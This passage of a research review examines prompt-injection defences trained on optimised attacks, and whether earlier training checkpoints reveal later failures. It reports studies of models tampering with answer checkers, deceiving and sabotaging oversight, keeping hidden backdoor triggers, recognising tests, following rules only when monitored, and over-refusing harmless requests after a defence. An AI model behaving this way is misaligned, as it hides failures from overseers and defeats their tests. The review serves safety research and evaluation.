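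A more serious problem is that training and testing used the same planted instruction. All the training examples taught the model not to print one particular word, and the test measured how often it printed that word. The model may have learned only to avoid that word. The 95% result for the instruction alone doesn't rule this out, because the original model already ignored the bare instruction nearly every time, so those examples contained no failure to correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using one instruction limits how far the result generalises, and call the experiment a preliminary proof of concept.

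The comparison with direct search is also flawed, because the two models trained on very different proportions of successful attacks. Direct search had beaten the defended model on only 6 of the 50 prompts, so at least 24 of its 30 training examples contained text that didn't work. The search through checkpoints had succeeded on 44 prompts, including all 20 of those held out, so 24 of its 30 training examples contained text that worked.

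Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to protect itself against strong attacks, not merely to recognise the odd-looking text that GCG produces. That may well be true, but any successful attack might have taught it the same thing. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from finding attacks through checkpoints or simply from having attacks that work.

### A fairer comparison

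A fair test would retrain one copy of the defended model on attack texts found through checkpoints and another on an equal number of equally effective texts found some other way. Direct search could supply the second set if the researchers ran it on more prompts and kept only the successes. At a success rate of 12%, collecting 30 successful texts would take about 250 prompts. If both retrained models did equally well, checkpoints would be useful for finding attacks efficiently but would have no special value as a source of training data.

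A third model could train on texts that worked against an intermediate checkpoint but failed against the finished model. If these texts also helped, the intermediate checkpoints would be useful for more than finding texts that work against the finished model.

The test should use planted instructions that never appeared in training, and start its searches from scratch. It would also need more prompts, about 90 held-out ones for each model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. Researchers should also check the retrained models on ordinary tasks, which Yang and colleagues don't report doing, because a model that ignored all its data would pass the attack test.

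### Attacks without checkpoints

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the retraining experiment, but other researchers have confirmed, without using checkpoints, that the defences are weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attacks adapted to each one. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case tested. Against Meta-SecAlign, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while a search in which a language model kept rewriting the planted instruction succeeded 96% of the time.

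Checkpoints are therefore one of several ways to expose these weaknesses. Their advantage is that a developer can use them to make an existing search algorithm much stronger without inventing a new attack.

Nasr and colleagues also argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. Drawing on the history of image classifiers, they say attacks have to be optimised inside the training loop, against the model as it changes.

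### A larger retraining experiment

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompt injection. For each training example, one language model proposes planted instructions, the current checkpoint responds to them, and another model scores how far the checkpoint obeyed. After repeated attempts, the program trains the checkpoint on the highest-scoring instruction. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way produced 19,157 optimised injections, found against a series of its checkpoints. The researchers saved these injections and also used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

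Yang and colleagues' method would have been far too slow for this. Judging by their figures, each prompt takes about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, so 19,157 examples would take about 49,000 hours. Chen and colleagues' whole training run on the Llama model took 288 processor-hours.

They also changed the loss. DPO compares the model with the undefended copy on the injected input, where that copy tends to obey the injection. The model can therefore satisfy the loss by being somewhat better than a very poor standard. SecPO shows the undefended copy the same input without the injection:

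$$L_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - d_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big)$$

Suppose the undefended copy's preference for the good response is −10 with the injection and +20 without it, the model in training has reached +10, and β is 0.1. The number inside σ is then 2 under DPO and −1 under SecPO. An example's influence on the next update is proportional to σ of minus that number, which is 0.12 under DPO and 0.73 under SecPO, so this example has about six times as much influence under SecPO.

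The table shows success rates for three kinds of fresh attack on 1,024 test prompts with varied planted instructions. The two search attacks could make up to 800 attempts per prompt. The third, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each model separately, had ten attempts per prompt.

| Model and training | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, simple injections | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
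| Llama, optimised injections | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama, optimised injections and new loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, simple injections | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, injections saved from Llama | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, saved injections and new loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

This is much better evidence of general robustness than the 20-prompt test, because neither the planted instructions nor the attack methods came from training. The two search attacks resemble the one used in training, since in all three a language model revises the attack's wording in response to feedback, but the trained attacker works differently and did even worse. The defended models also scored about as well as the undefended ones on six benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

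The Qwen results partly contradict Nasr and colleagues' claim about fixed sets, because Qwen became far more robust after training on attacks prepared in advance. However, those attacks had come out of a training loop, and with the DPO loss they protected Qwen less well than Llama against the two search attacks. The models differ in too many ways to tell whether reusing the attacks caused this difference.

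Switching to the new loss while keeping the same saved injections cut the genetic search's success rate against Qwen from 60.9% to 13.3%. Yang and colleagues retrained their model with DPO, so the 50% attack success rate that remained may reflect the loss as much as the training examples.

Chen and colleagues show that strong attacks make better training data than weak ones, but not whether it matters how a developer finds them. They didn't compare injections found against a changing series of checkpoints with equally strong ones found against a single fixed model. In their main tests, the attacker also couldn't read the model's parameters, so the tests don't cover the kind of search that Yang and colleagues ran. In a test on 80 tasks where the model used tools, seven attacks still succeeded. Successful attacks often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

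## From 2025: Failures that earlier checkpoints do not show

Yang and colleagues could follow an attack from one checkpoint to the next because the undefended model was already vulnerable to it. Other failures first appear late in training, so the records of earlier checkpoints contain no examples of them.

A second term in Uesato and colleagues' toy model can represent such failures:

$$f(x,\theta) = g_1(x)\,h_1(\theta) + g_2(x)\,h_2(\theta)$$

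The first term covers failures that training gradually removes, so h₁ shrinks from checkpoint to checkpoint. The second covers failures that start late, so h₂ is zero at the early checkpoints. A predictor trained on those checkpoints can learn g₁ but gets no information about g₂. If nine tenths of the finished model's failures come from the second term, the predictor may still find a failure quickly, but it will be one from the first term. The estimated failure rate could easily be ten times too low. Uesato and colleagues therefore require earlier agents to fail in related ways.

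### Failures that need a new ability

A model can't fail in a way that requires a skill it lacks. Reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task properly) often requires such a skill. For example, a model that cheats on a programming exercise by changing the tests has to be able to find and edit them. An earlier checkpoint without that skill would fail the exercise, and a tester reading its records would see bad code but no cheating.

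The cheating may still have an earlier source. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a small environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed it. The behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task. A checkpoint saved between the two stages might therefore have given some warning, but one saved before fine-tuning would not have.

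Reward hacking can also lead to other misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, though not to every kind of misbehaviour. A tester who had seen an early checkpoint cheat would have known to look at coding tasks, but might not have thought to test for sabotage.

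*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking found that a model given further safety training still misbehaved in some contexts. A checkpoint from before the safety training might have misbehaved in more of them.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general ability grows fairly smoothly as developers put more into training, which would let them find problems step by step. But a particular behaviour can change suddenly even if general ability doesn't.

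### Sharp changes within one run

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied example. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security holes, and it starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for when in training this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and fine-tuned matching copies on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its matching copy.

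Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both 40-step runs, and three more did so in one. The table shows the last saved checkpoint before the difference became significant.

| Model and run | Last checkpoint without misalignment | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Step 36 | 98.5% |
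| Qwen3-235B, first run | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 28 | 87.2% |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the score stayed close to that of the matching copy until step 8, then fell sharply and ended about three points lower. A tester using the step-8 checkpoint would have found plenty of insecure code but few or no signs of the malicious answers that came later. A smaller model would not have been a reliable stand-in either, because only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned in both runs.

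However, a checkpoint without significant misalignment may still have some. If one completion in 1,000 were malicious, a sample of 720 would have about an even chance of containing none, and one or two would hardly affect the average. So the change may be less abrupt than it looks. A search designed for rare outputs, like the kind Angell and colleagues describe, might find the behaviour in earlier checkpoints.

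Misalignment increased more gradually when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for giving bad advice, so intermediate checkpoints would have shown some of it.

They also broke the model's internal activity down into about two million features and found one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. By checking this feature, they could sometimes tell that a way of training would cause misalignment before tests of the model's answers revealed it. An early checkpoint might therefore be informative even when its answers look normal, but a tester would have to know which feature to check.

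### Models that can recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of the inputs it doesn't recognise as tests and none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of a developer's tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. If a later checkpoint recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%. The developer would see a fourfold improvement, but the model would still fail on 10% of ordinary inputs, so the earlier checkpoint would have given the better estimate.

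Real models may not behave this way. A model can say that a question looks like a test and then answer as it would have anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a model says it is being tested, whether its internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, and whether that difference affects what it writes. In all six open models studied, a simple classifier could distinguish tests from ordinary use based on internal activity, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

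*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that a developer who chooses the checkpoint that triggers a monitor least often may accidentally choose the one that hides its misbehaviour best. The paper says this effect is probably minor. Even so, it means Uesato and colleagues' method of choosing the safest of 50 checkpoints would need more care with a model that can recognise tests.

### Inputs that developers can't construct

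A deceptive model might choose when to fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a hypothetical model that fails only when it is given the factors of an enormous number. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication, but developers have no practical way to find them.

A blind search would fail even if the trigger were much simpler. If the trigger were a single 20-digit number, a tester making a million attempts a second would need about three million years to try them all. Even if every earlier checkpoint had the weakness, a predictor would have no failures from them to learn from.

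The argument shows only that a long series of passed tests can't rule out such a model, not that training would produce one.

### Training on internal states

In response, the DeepMind paper proposes doing without a real input. A model turns its input into internal activity, and the bad behaviour depends on that activity. Developers could therefore create the internal state the model would have if it believed it had seen the right factors, and train it to behave well in that state, without having to find the factors.

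Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested a general version of this idea. They split the network into an early part, f, which turns an input into internal activity, and a later part, g, which turns that activity into an output. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

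This is almost the same as Mądry and colleagues' formula, except that the attacker adds the change δ to the internal activity instead of the image. The limit ε keeps the change small. The search may reach internal states that no real input could produce, so it can find failures that nobody knows how to trigger.

Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in their models by adding misleading examples to the training data. They then trained the models further on clean data, using ordinary adversarial training, its internal version, or random internal changes. None of this training used the triggers. For each method, they plotted robustness against accuracy on normal data at many settings and checkpoints, and measured the area under the curve of best results.

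For an image classifier tested on 18 kinds of attack it hadn't trained on, the improvement from training with internal attacks was 68% greater than from ordinary adversarial training. It was also 68% greater for removing triggers in the form of a small added patch, but only 1.5% greater for triggers that occur naturally in photographs. For a classifier trained on Redwood Research's story data, the advantage was about 1%, both against human-written attacks and in removing triggers.

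The method can fix failures without examples of them, but how well it works depends heavily on the kind of failure. A patch trigger is far simpler than the case in the DeepMind argument, where the internal state would have to represent a particular belief. The DeepMind paper adds that developers must restrict which states they create. Otherwise they might create one in which the model believes its developers want the bad action, and penalizing the action in that state could teach the model not to do what its developers want.

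Defences of this type may also make models less useful. LLM-LAT, which appears from its name to be one, made Llama 3.1 refuse nearly every harmless request in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' tests.

### Training that strengthened a hidden trigger

In some of Casper and colleagues' experiments, both ordinary and internal adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its hidden trigger. They compare this with a better-known 2024 result by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave deceptively in response to a trigger and then tried to remove the behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that adversarial training taught those models to hide the deception better, and the trigger still worked.

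A plausible explanation is that the attacks used in training resembled the trigger without containing it. A model can do well in such training either by dropping the bad behaviour or by learning to recognise the trigger more precisely. The same could happen with inputs collected from earlier checkpoints. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the model can learn to handle them all and still fail when the trigger appears.

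Researchers planted the triggers in both studies, so the results show that training can fail this way, but not how often it would fail on problems that arose naturally. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned more generally that adversarial training can make language models less robust to attacks they haven't trained on. It described training on internal states as still preliminary.

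*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) finetunes only a limited set of a model's parameters to look for hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. In an idealised test on five models with hidden behaviours and five without, the method gave evidence of which models had them.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares the change in parameters between two checkpoints with the changes caused by known harmful and harmless fine-tuning. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the resulting score ranked checkpoints almost perfectly by how much of their fine-tuning had rewarded harmful compliance (correlations of 0.986 to 0.992). The method doesn't run the model, so it doesn't need an input that triggers the failure. But it does need examples of the kind of harmful training it is meant to detect,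 and these may not exist for an unforeseen failure.

### Earlier checkpoints that fail openly

An earlier checkpoint sometimes reveals more than a later one. *AuditBench* (2026) built models with hidden behaviours for others to practise finding. At first, many of the models readily confessed when asked, which made the exercise too easy, so the researchers trained them not to. Someone with the earlier versions could have learned what to look for by asking them.

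Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which made them openly misaligned, and then tried to repair them, as a developer might, by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give malicious answers when the prompt contained a cue related to code. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment, but that may be true only of questions without such a cue.

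The cue can greatly affect how often a model misbehaves. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. The model gave malicious answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25.0% when it was told to format its answers as code.

Rerunning the exact prompts that the openly misaligned checkpoint failed on would therefore reveal little misbehaviour in the repaired model. A tester could still learn from those failures what kind of misbehaviour to expect, and use the data that caused it to choose which cues to try.

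In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) measured something similar before and after reinforcement learning. They gave a model a strong goal of helping users, then rewarded it for following business rules that made it less helpful, such as a rule to recommend a paid plan to people who needed only the free one. All the training took place under monitoring, so following the rules only when monitored earned the same reward as always following them.

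| Rule | Followed when monitored, before | Followed when unmonitored, before | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan | 9.9% | 0.0% | 10 points | 95 points |
| Withhold answers on some topics | 19.4% | 1.4% | 18 points | 43 points |
| Skip code checks for free users | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1 point | 61 points |

A gap of 95 points means that after training, the model followed the first rule in at least 95% of monitored episodes and at most 5% of unmonitored ones. The earlier checkpoint had broken that rule in about 90% of monitored episodes, so monitored tests would have revealed the behaviour before reinforcement learning but almost entirely missed it afterwards.

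The researchers chose the model's initial traits to make this possible, and a control model without those traits mostly didn't develop the same pattern. For the second and third rules, the gap shrank in some runs when training continued. The result also did not appear in one of the other model families they tried. The experiment is evidence that ordinary-looking rewards can turn an open failure into a concealed one, but not that they usually do.

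Nobody seems to have tested whether the open failures of an earlier checkpoint help find the concealed failures of a later one. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' models would be poor subjects for such a test. The earlier checkpoint broke the rules in 81% to 99% of monitored episodes, so its failures would include nearly every task and hardly narrow the search.

A better test would start with a checkpoint that openly fails on perhaps a tenth of its tasks and a later checkpoint that fails only when unmonitored. Researchers would run the later checkpoint, unmonitored, on the tasks the earlier one failed and on an equal number of randomly chosen tasks. If it failed more often on the first set, they could train it on half of that set and then search for new failures, using tasks and signs of monitoring that did not appear in the training.
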